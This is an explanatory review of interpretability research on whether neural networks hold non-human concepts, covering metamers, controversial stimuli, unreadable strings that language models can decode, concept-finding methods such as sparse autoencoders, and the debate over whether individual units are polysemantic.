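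Resistance to attack alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's resistance and how recognisable its metamers were (ρ = 0.31). They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image network. The two resisted attacks equally well, but the one that smoothed its internal images before shrinking them had metamers that were much easier to recognise.

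### Quirks of a single network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, a widely used image network. Across 219 layers of the image networks, the metamers that people recognised easily were largely the ones that other networks also recognised easily.

Many of these groupings are therefore specific to one trained network rather than shared across networks. Non-robust features are better candidates for non-human concepts in this respect, because separately trained networks share them. Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, so it appears to remove some of the quirks without adding new ones.

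People may have quirks of their own. Nobody can make a metamer for one particular person's visual system, because that would require detailed access to their brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that fairly simple changes to networks remove many of the quirks, so a system can recognise objects without them. This doesn't show that people lack such quirks.

If quirks of individual networks are to blame, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted noise to match four convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, taking ten steps for one network before moving to the next. The late-layer metamers became recognisable, though the study did not formally test people. About 25 other networks classified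 these metamers correctly about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

The result was different for transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another. Images generated to match the late layers of four standard transformers at once looked unnatural and were unrecognisable. Transformers may share non-human groupings, but the search may also have failed to find a good match for all four. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

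### Images that make two networks disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used people to decide between networks. They created images that two networks classify differently, so at least one of the networks must be wrong about each image. For an image that network *A* should label 7 and network *B* should label 3, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

min{*p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7)}

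Here *p*_A(7) is the probability that network *A* assigns to the image containing a 7. Suppose *A* gives 0.9 for 7 and 0.1 for 3, while *B* gives 0.8 for 3 and 0.05 for 7. The four numbers are then 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the score is the smallest, 0.8. The score is high only when each network gives a high probability to its own answer and a low probability to the other's. The researchers started from noise, adjusted the pixels to raise the score, and treated a score of 0.75 as controversial enough.

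In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 controversial images, made with nine digit-reading networks, and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For each image, they rated the probability that each digit was present and could give every digit zero. The second experiment used seven networks that classify small colour photographs. Two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones.

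When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless, and people agreed with neither network. When an ordinary digit classifier was paired with a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like and not just how to tell digits apart, the images almost always showed a recognisable digit, and it was the one the generative model had chosen.

A generative model predicted people's ratings best in the digit experiment, and a partly generative model predicted them best in the photograph experiment. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average ratings did. On the ordinary images alone, some standard classifiers predicted ratings better than these two models, so a test limited to such images would have ranked the networks differently.

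### Text that people cannot read

Language models also accept inputs that look like nonsense. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for unreadable strings that models could translate back into a given sentence. They shuffled the sentence's words and inserted exclamation marks. They then repeatedly tried replacing single tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept the version from which two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, were most likely to recover the original. A sentence about a rise in GoldMine's share price became a jumble of code fragments, punctuation and stray words.

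To test whether models could use the strings, Duan and colleagues asked ordinary questions about them. One task concerned invented entities, so models could not answer from memory. The other used 100 easy arithmetic word problems. The table gives average accuracy with the original text, the shuffled starting point, and the final string.

| Models | Task | Original text | Shuffled words | Unreadable string |
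|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two used in the search | Invented entities | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Two used in the search | Arithmetic | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Five others | Invented entities | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Five others | Arithmetic | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The strings work on models not used in the search, including GPT-4o, which scored 88% and 53%, whereas most metamers do not transfer to other networks. But the models do not treat the strings as fully equivalent to the originals, especially when an answer depends on how several facts relate to each other.

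The strings can also serve as training data. Duan and colleagues rewrote the instructions in 1,000 instruction–answer pairs as unreadable strings and trained three models on the pairs. These models won 47% to 52% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on the readable instructions. The answers were still in plain English, and much of what the models learned may have come from them. On a separate set of benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% with either kind of instruction and 58.2% when the instructions were blank. Instructions mattered more for the larger Llama-3-70B, which scored 76.0% with readable ones, 74.8% with unreadable ones and 63.1% with blanks.

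The explanation probably involves familiar concepts. When Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time, deleting those that also appeared in the original sentence usually had the largest effect. The models seem to pick out these keywords, ignore the rest and work out the order, partly with help from the question. A patient reader can also find "stock", "price", "Inc." and "20%" in the GoldMine string. When the researchers did not let the search use the original words, the strings worked much less well.

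One result suggests that keywords are not the full explanation. Models trained on unreadable arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new unreadable ones, compared with 20.6% for models trained on readable versions. The unreadable strings must share some regularities that a model can learn, though it may only be learning to ignore common types of clutter.

### From unrecognisable to non-human

An input that a network recognises but people cannot is weak evidence that the network has a non-human concept. Metamers show which differences a network ignores, but a concept must also be useful for something. Human eyes group a red–green mixture with pure yellow light because they have only a few types of colour receptor, not because people find that grouping useful. Similarly, a network that labels static as an elephant may have a roughly human concept of elephants that fails on strange inputs.

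Static is very different from the photographs these networks are trained on. Feather and colleagues point out that many different functions fit the same training data, so networks that agree on natural images can be expected to differ on other inputs. Training rewards a network for getting photographs right and does little to constrain its responses to noise, so a grouping that appears only in noise has never helped the network do anything.

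Unfamiliar inputs explain only part of this. Golan and colleagues trained one digit classifier on many pictures that were not digits, and it still labelled meaningless images as digits. Adversarially trained image networks also learn from photographs, only slightly altered, yet people recognise their metamers more easily than those of standard networks.

The search method also matters, because a layer has a vast number of metamers and each search finds only a few. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a metamer looked more like the target photograph or the noise the search started from. Participants chose the photograph about 5% of the time for a standard ResNet50 and 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained one.

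The researchers then replaced the human judges with a computed measure of visual similarity and varied the search. Favouring smooth, natural-looking images raised the standard network's score from 0% to 16%. Favouring images that looked unlike the target lowered the adversarially trained network's score from 51% to 14%. A few unrecognisable metamers therefore show that a network's grouping includes images people would leave out, but they don't show what share of the grouping those images make up.

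In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) kept their search closer to natural images by using an image generator trained on them. They looked for images that kept one output unit active, such as the unit for cups, but differed as much as possible from the original image at an earlier stage of the network. Maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer mostly changed texture, and maximising it in a deep layer changed pose or viewpoint. People can describe all these differences, and often ignore them when naming an object.

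Even so, 25 people who saw such pictures for a twentieth of a second recognised the ones made for a standard network less often than the ones made for an adversarially trained network. The gap narrowed when the search targeted deep layers, because the standard network's pictures became easier to recognise and the other network's became harder. This test is looser than a metamer test because it preserves one unit's response rather than a whole layer's. Even that response fell by about a third on average when Tausani and colleagues checked pictures made for the adversarially trained network by maximising pixel differences.

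## How can a category be found without naming it first?

Adversarial images and metamers show that a network groups some inputs differently than people do, but they don't identify the categories behind those differences. To find the categories, researchers have to study the network's activations. They can start from a human category and search the activations for a match, or they can look for patterns in the activations first and name them afterward.

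### Starting from a human label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched single units in image networks to words. They merged several collections of pictures in which people had labelled what each region shows, which gave them 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and kitchens. A unit in these networks produces a map of activations, one for each position in the picture. The researchers set a cut-off that only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations exceed, and treated the positions above it as the unit's active region. They then compared this region with the region labelled as a given concept:

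IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

Here *M* is the unit's active region in a picture, *L* is the labelled region, and the bars stand for area. The score, called intersection over union, is the total area the two regions share across many pictures, divided by the total area that either covers. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04.

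Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low and notes that it is unexplained. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 400, and the two regions share 20. The score is 20/480, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 80% of its active region lies outside the lamp. The 0.5% cut-off may partly explain the low threshold. If sky covers a tenth of all pixels, a unit active only on sky can score at most about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Even at 0.04, only a small fraction of units qualified as detectors in ResNet, the network with the most readable units.

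The remaining units may still follow familiar categories, because, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit will score badly if it matches a human concept missing from their labels. This seems to have happened in the first layer of one network. Human raters agreed on a description for 57 of the 96 units there, but they accepted the method's label for only 37% of those, compared with 71% in the last layer tested. The labels included too few simple colours and textures. Since the method can only match units to concepts on its list, it can't identify a concept that people don't have.

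Whether a unit is readable also depends on how one divides the activations into units. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserved all the information, and a network adjusted to undo it would give the same answers. But the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. A researcher who saw only the rotated units would have found most of them unreadable, even though the network contained many familiar concepts.

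Concept activation vectors remove the need for a fixed list. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept through examples. To test "striped", a user collects a few dozen photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A probe learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction at right angles to the boundary between them, *v*, is the concept's vector. The next step is to test whether a small move in this direction raises the network's score for, say, "zebra":

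*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the layer's activation vector for picture *x*, *h* is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a zebra score, and ∇*h* lists how fast that score changes with each activation. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

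Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and kept a result only if the scores differed consistently from 0.5. Stripes passed this test for zebras, and redness passed it for fire engines.

TCAV cannot discover a category that nobody has thought of, because the user needs the category to choose the examples. The vector made from those examples may also represent something other than what the user intended. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from photographs of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the photographs.

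In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) connects these difficulties to two older philosophical arguments. According to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, the best explanation on a list may still be false, since the true one may not be on it. Network dissection has this problem because it can only choose among its own labels. If people inspect the pictures themselves instead, they face what W. V. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference, because the same examples can fit several meanings. Where a person sees a plane, the network may have detected a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz recommends combining independent methods and putting more trust in concepts that several of them find.

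Pierucci and colleagues extend the criticism to interpretability research as a whole. Networks could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts such as sentiment and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. They argue that researchers may find familiar concepts because of where they look. Most methods begin with a human concept, and researchers often judge even the others by whether people can name the results. This is a good reason not to treat the findings as a fair sample of what networks contain, but it is not evidence that the rest is strange. Pierucci and colleagues expect the concepts in language models to overlap heavily with human ones, because these models learn mostly from human writing.

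Researchers can at least measure how much a list of named concepts leaves out. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a completeness score, which compares the network's normal accuracy with the best accuracy possible when only the readings for the named concepts are available:

completeness = (accuracy from named concepts − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

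If a network is normally right 90% of the time, chance is 10%, and the named concepts alone allow 50% accuracy, then the concepts account for 40 of the 80 percentage points above chance, and the score is 0.5. Missing one concept can lower the score from 1 to 0. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network that reports whether a random string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Someone who knows every digit can predict its answer perfectly, but someone who lacks a single digit can only guess. A low score shows that the list of concepts is incomplete, but the missing item may be an ordinary concept that nobody thought to include.

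### Letting the activations form the groups

Methods that need no labels start with a large table of activations, *A*, in which each row is the activation vector for one input, such as a piece of a picture. They look for two tables, *Z* and *D*, that make this error as small as possible:

‖*A* − *ZD*‖²

Each row of *D* is a candidate feature, and each row of *Z* gives the amount of each feature in one input. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that several well-known methods solve this problem with different restrictions on *Z* and *D*.

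One of them, ACE, cuts pictures into segments, such as a wheel or a patch of grass, and runs each segment through the network. It then sorts the activation vectors into clusters around shared averages. Each segment belongs to exactly one cluster, so each row of *Z* contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. CRAFT instead uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows mixtures. It permits no negative numbers, so features can add to one another but cannot cancel out.

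Suppose in a layer with two units, wheels produce the vector (3, 0) and grass produces (0, 2). A piece of a picture that shows both might produce (3, 2). Clustering around the first two vectors would group this piece with the wheels and ignore the grass, while factorisation would describe it exactly as the sum of the wheel and grass vectors.

Sparse autoencoders also allow mixtures, but they use a much larger dictionary and only a few features for each input. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, takes an activation vector *h* and computes the amounts

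*z* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *a*) + *b*)

where training sets *W*, *a* and *b*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, gives the reconstruction *Dz* (with the directions as columns again). The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the amounts. If λ is 0.1, using a feature in the amount 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than 0.2. A common variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the *K* largest entries of *z*.

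According to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, the reason for sparsity is that each text or picture involves only a few of the many concepts that may occur across a whole collection. The loss does not refer to any human category.

This process gives a researcher a numbered feature, its direction, the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a way to change it and observe the effects. Naming the feature is a separate step. Often a researcher gives a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that do not, and asks what the first group has in common. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and then names the features from a large vocabulary. This last step reintroduces a fixed list of human words, so a feature with no good match might receive the nearest word.

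### A feature for everywhere but the rabbit

Fel and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to DINOv2, an image network that Meta trained on unlabelled photographs. DINOv2 divides a picture into 256 patches and computes a vector of 768 activations for each, plus five vectors that belong to no particular patch. Using 1.4 million photographs, they built a dictionary of 32,000 features, with at most eight active per patch. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often produce different features each time they are trained, so they required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The dictionary accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

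A linear classifier that assigns labels such as "rabbit" based on DINOv2's activations was used to find which features help to recognise objects. The score for a label is approximately a sum with one term per feature, where each term is the amount of the feature multiplied by how well its direction lines up with the classifier's weights for that label. The average size of each term shows how important the feature is.

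For rabbits, foxes, cats and several other classes, one of the three most important features was active across much of the picture but not on the animal. It stopped responding when the animal was removed, so it was not just detecting background. Fel and colleagues then hid random parts of each picture, running the network 8,000 times per explanation. For each location, they averaged the feature's activation over the runs in which that location was visible. The animal mattered most, even though the feature was not active there. They call such features "Elsewhere" features and summarize the rule as "not the object, but the object exists".

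People have no everyday category like this because they usually group parts of a scene by what they show, such as grass, sofa or sky. The Elsewhere feature for rabbits groups a patch of grass with a patch of sofa because there is a rabbit somewhere else in each picture. It leaves out an identical patch of grass from a picture without a rabbit, and also the rabbit itself. "The rabbit's surroundings" comes close, but people use that idea to describe where a rabbit is, and they don't need it to recognise the rabbit because they can look at the animal itself.

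The category makes more sense given how DINOv2 works. The network passes information between patches, and the classifier relies partly on an average over all of them, so a signal on the grass can count as much as one on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence out could also help when something hides part of the animal.

The masking test is good evidence that the feature depends on the animal, but weaker evidence that DINOv2 itself uses the feature, because the test changed the picture rather than the feature and the classifier was added to the network later. The gap in the feature's activation over the animal could come partly from the autoencoder. It allows only eight features per patch, so more specific rabbit features might displace this one on the rabbit itself. The underlying category could then be the familiar "pictures that contain a rabbit".

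If the feature is what it seems to be, it is new but easy to learn. One sentence can explain it, so by Freiesleben's definition it probably became a human concept once Fel and colleagues described it.

Most of the other features described are more familiar. The 50 most important features for outlining objects all follow edges. Those for judging distance fall mainly into three groups, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. Vision scientists already knew about all three cues. Hundreds of features are active only in the extra vectors and respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lighting.

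### What counts as unknown

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. On 113 yes-or-no tasks they cite, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the original activations. This is unsurprising, since a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original. But in one study, researchers used autoencoders to find which concepts in news headlines predict reader engagement, and obtained more statistically significant hypotheses than with other methods.

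Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance as the answer to the question. The concept itself may be ordinary. For example, a researcher might discover that surprise predicts clicks on headlines without learning anything new about what surprise is. Most such discoveries are therefore new facts about human concepts.

One example is closer to a non-human concept. When a language model added 36 and 59, one active feature stood for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50 and another for a final digit of 5, and together they led to the answer 95. The first category is easy to understand, but someone adding column by column would not need it.

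Peng and colleagues also point out that an unreliable feature need not lead to a false conclusion. Once researchers can describe what a feature stands for, they can label the data for that concept directly and check the result without the autoencoder. But if they can't describe it, they can't label new inputs independently, and the feature itself is the only guide to where the supposed concept applies.

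### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

A dictionary treats every feature as a straight direction, which suits some concepts badly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. Its activations for the days of the week form a loop, so Sunday is next to Monday. Colours form a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness along another dimension. The researchers call these shapes manifolds. The shapes also affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's possible answers changed smoothly.

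Two coordinates are enough to locate a point on a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, day *n* is at an angle θ = 360° × *n*/7, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. A small, fixed group of features could therefore represent all seven days. An autoencoder can also cover the circle piece by piece, with one feature for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. They trained five types of autoencoder on the model and found a messier result they call dilution, in which there are many overlapping features, more than the shape requires. For calendar years, most autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade.

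A feature for years ending in 7 could be a fragment of the model's ordinary representation of time, though a researcher might take it for a very odd category. The DINOv2 dictionary contains simpler cases, such as two nearly opposite directions for white shirts and black shirts, which count as two features but may be the two ends of one scale.

To put the fragments back together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features tend to be active at the same time. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

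*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *b*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is +1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not, *b*ᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active overall, and *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features. A positive link means the two tend to be active together, and a negative link means they tend to exclude each other. For example, features for Monday and Tuesday may almost never be active on the same word. This strong negative link is a clue that they belong to the same concept. In a test on days, colours and temperatures, these links sorted the features into the right groups, but the similarity of their directions did not.

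Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks how much error and imprecision there is in scientific measurements. Scientists have long had that concept, so this was another discovery about the model rather than a new category. Bhalla and colleagues consider the regrouping a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the links.

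### Locating a category without interpreting it

Researchers may still be unable to describe some features or groups of features, but they can study them because, as Pierucci and colleagues argue, they can designate a representation without interpreting it. Designating a representation means specifying it by its coordinates or by the procedure that isolates it.

They set three criteria for a candidate non-human representation:

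- Researchers can identify it reliably across a defined set of contexts.
- Intervening on it changes the network's later computation or its behaviour.
- Attempts to describe it give weak or inconsistent results, while the representation itself remains stable.

For the second criterion, they recommend comparing the intervention with equally large changes in random directions, since almost any large disturbance will affect the output. Researchers should also choose which effect to measure during an exploratory stage, then test it on new data. The effect need not mean anything to people, as long as researchers measure it consistently. For example, it could be a higher probability that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter *a*.

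The Elsewhere features meet the first criterion, since they recur across many classes. We can't tell whether they meet the second without an intervention on the features themselves. They fail the third, because Fel and colleagues' description is clear and seems to fit. They are poor candidates by this standard, even though nobody seems to have had the category before.

The third criterion is the hardest to apply. A concept beyond human understanding would produce weak and inconsistent descriptions, but so would a poor describer, a mixture of familiar concepts, or a fragment of a larger shape. The first two criteria do not rule out a fragment. For example, a feature for years ending in 7 could be stable and affect the model's answers, but still look strange until someone found the features for the other nine digits.

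## Is an unreadable unit a strange concept, a mixture or an artefact?

The most famous unreadable unit is 4e:55, which is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers built in 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described it as responding to cat faces and the fronts of cars. People have no category that covers those two things and little else, so 4e:55 became the standard example of a polysemantic unit. Cammarata abandoned that description in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, and now thinks the unit detects V shapes.

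The unit responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars seen at an angle, both of which narrow to a point. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pool table is better evidence than the foxes that the unit responds to a shape rather than to cats and cars separately. If the unit simply combined a cat detector with a car detector, a fox might still activate it by looking like a cat, but there would be no reason for it to respond to a pool table.

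On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape. This is a weaker claim than the one that spread in October. A pure V detector would respond to any V, whereas the revised wording allows for a unit that responds more strongly to a cat's V than to a bare one. However, the 2020 description, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, included cat legs, which fit a V less obviously than faces do.

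Cammarata also found more than a hundred similar units in InceptionV1. Each responds to one pose, the way an object is turned or angled, whether it is a car, a dog or something else. People understand poses but seldom sort photographs by them. Someone who expects each unit to represent a kind of object will see only a jumble of dogs and cars.

### Five concepts in two units

For years, most researchers explained units like 4e:55 by superposition. In an ideal image classifier, each unit would respond to one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. In superposition, features overlap instead, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), polysemantic units had blocked much of the early work on this network, and researchers attributed them to superposition.

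Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with two units that hold five concepts. In the version below, the concepts are 72 degrees apart around a circle, and activations can be negative.

| Concept | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Ship | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Piano | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the products. When only a dog is present, the result is 1.00 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and "piano", and −0.81 for the other two concepts. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore picks out "dog" alone, and it works the same way when any other concept is present on its own.

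The scheme fails when concepts occur together. A dog and a heart produce activations of 0.19 and 0.59, which give 0.19 for "dog", 0.19 for "heart" and 0.62 for "apple". The network misses the dog and the heart and wrongly detects an apple. But if each concept appears independently in one input out of a hundred, a given pair appears together in only one out of ten thousand, so the network may gain more from the extra concepts than it loses from the errors.

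A researcher who looked only at unit B would find that it responds to apples and hearts, and could spend a long time looking for a connection that doesn't exist. Swapping "heart" and "piano" in the table would work equally well, and unit B would then respond to apples and pianos. So if superposition explains a strange unit, the unit's grouping is an accident of storage and not a concept, human or otherwise.

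A unit can end up with several meanings without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the network has no more concepts than units, but the concepts' directions do not line up with individual units. If "dog" is (0.7, 0.7) and "apple" is (0.7, −0.7), the first unit responds equally to both, though the two concepts do not interfere with each other. Bau and colleagues produced this deliberately when they rotated a layer and lost most of its readable units. The other two possibilities are that the network represents a property by something other than a straight direction, and that it builds its answers from parts without having separate features.

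### How "iy" grew into "do it yourself"

Cammarata's rival explanation is that a unit acquires its meanings one at a time, each growing out of an earlier one. His main example is a unit in a language model that began by detecting the letters "iy". Later in training it detected "diy", which contains those letters, and later still "do it yourself", which does not but means the same as "diy". He calls this recursive generalization. Each step is small, but the unit's final list of triggers looks arbitrary to someone who has not seen the intermediate step.

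Under both explanations, a unit can respond to things that seem unrelated, but the two predict different effects of network size. If superposition is the cause, a network with too few units should pack more unrelated things into each one. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that this did not happen. In small versions, one unit responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate units for particular kinds.

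Cammarata found almost no readable units in the last layer of the original network. After he added later design changes that help deep layers learn, without altering the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that the original design made the units unreadable, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from a different network. He therefore retrained the original design and followed its least readable units through training. They appeared to expand to neighbouring features rather than random ones.

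Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that had introduced superposition to the field. A circuit is a group of connected units that perform a step together. In this one, a car feature in one layer seemed to spread over a set of dog units in the next. In 2019 he and Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses the combination. This is a serious objection, because superposition is useful only if something separates the overlapping features again. He knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

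The two explanations may apply to different parts of a network. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer adds its results to a running vector for each word, called the residual stream. The units in this debate belong to separate blocks within the layers, called MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP units. She argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression more. She also points out that one method for splitting a model into its working parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are units. If she is right, single MLP units may be fairly easy to read, while directions in the residual stream, where many researchers train sparse autoencoders, still overlap.

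### Counting the readable units

A unit in a recent language model can have two jobs. Its activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and the result can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two sides often respond to different things, so Cammarata counts them separately and calls them poles. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

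Earlier studies found far fewer interpretable units. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, a study of a small one-layer language model scored units from 0 to 14, and the median unit got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the figures of 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. The models, tools and definitions of success all differ. A closer comparison comes from GPT-2 XL, the older model with 307,200 units that the 2023 project examined. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its units have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but a different definition of "one main meaning" could change the figure much more.

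Cammarata acknowledges that the share of poles with a single meaning depends on how weak an activation one counts. One unit responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. A strict judge could count several meanings in each. When Cammarata considers only strong activations, he finds that about 97% of units are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small.

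An audit can also make a unit seem more mixed than it is. The auditing tool had listed several unrelated functions for the *Titanic* unit because it analysed each word using only the text before it. In many of these cases, the unit was predicting that the next word would be "boat".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) approaches the same problem by looking at how units affect the output. It describes a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in a text about the password-cracking software John the Ripper and in another about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the unit makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An automatic description of the unit, based on what activates it, doesn't mention the name.

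They found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count a unit that promotes "John" in one text and something unrelated in another, unless it also promotes both together. They also tested their ideas by switching units off and by moving a unit's output to other layers, where it usually kept roughly the same meaning.

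Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed measurements. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its blocks of units for each word. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these units' activations each time the model ran raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. Most of a unit's influence therefore comes from the rare occasions when it is highly active, which helps justify judging units by their strong activations.

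Tigges and colleagues then looked at which earlier units drive each unit and which later units use its output, and grouped these patterns into what they call modes. Most units had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The exceptions include a unit for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes ("Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending). They accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

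Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each unit, and a second model used the description to predict the unit's behaviour:

- It predicted whether the unit would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy. The other passages were random text, which makes this fairly easy. Telling Colorado from Utah would be a harder test than telling Colorado from a cake recipe.
- It estimated the unit's strong activations word by word. Putting these estimates in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from removing the unit, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
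- Guided by the description, it wrote text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The last result is impressive because a description that only listed what the passages that suggested it happened to have in common would be unlikely to produce a stronger example than any of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's calculations can be described as sparsely using MLP units as using sparse autoencoder features, so adding an autoencoder does not reduce the number of parts needed. But opinion was still divided. In the same month, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, treated polysemanticity as widespread and designed a team of AI agents to describe a unit's several meanings.

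### What the audits leave open

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" unit shows why this is hard to settle. During training, it came to respond to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one meaning with offshoots, but someone who accepts the same facts could reasonably count two.

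Nanda's other objection is about combinations of units. His example, reported in Hindustan Times, is a unit for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a unit for socks. The example is fanciful, but a concept could exist only as a pattern over many units, each with an ordinary meaning, and an audit of single units would never find it. Freiesleben made a similar point about human concepts.

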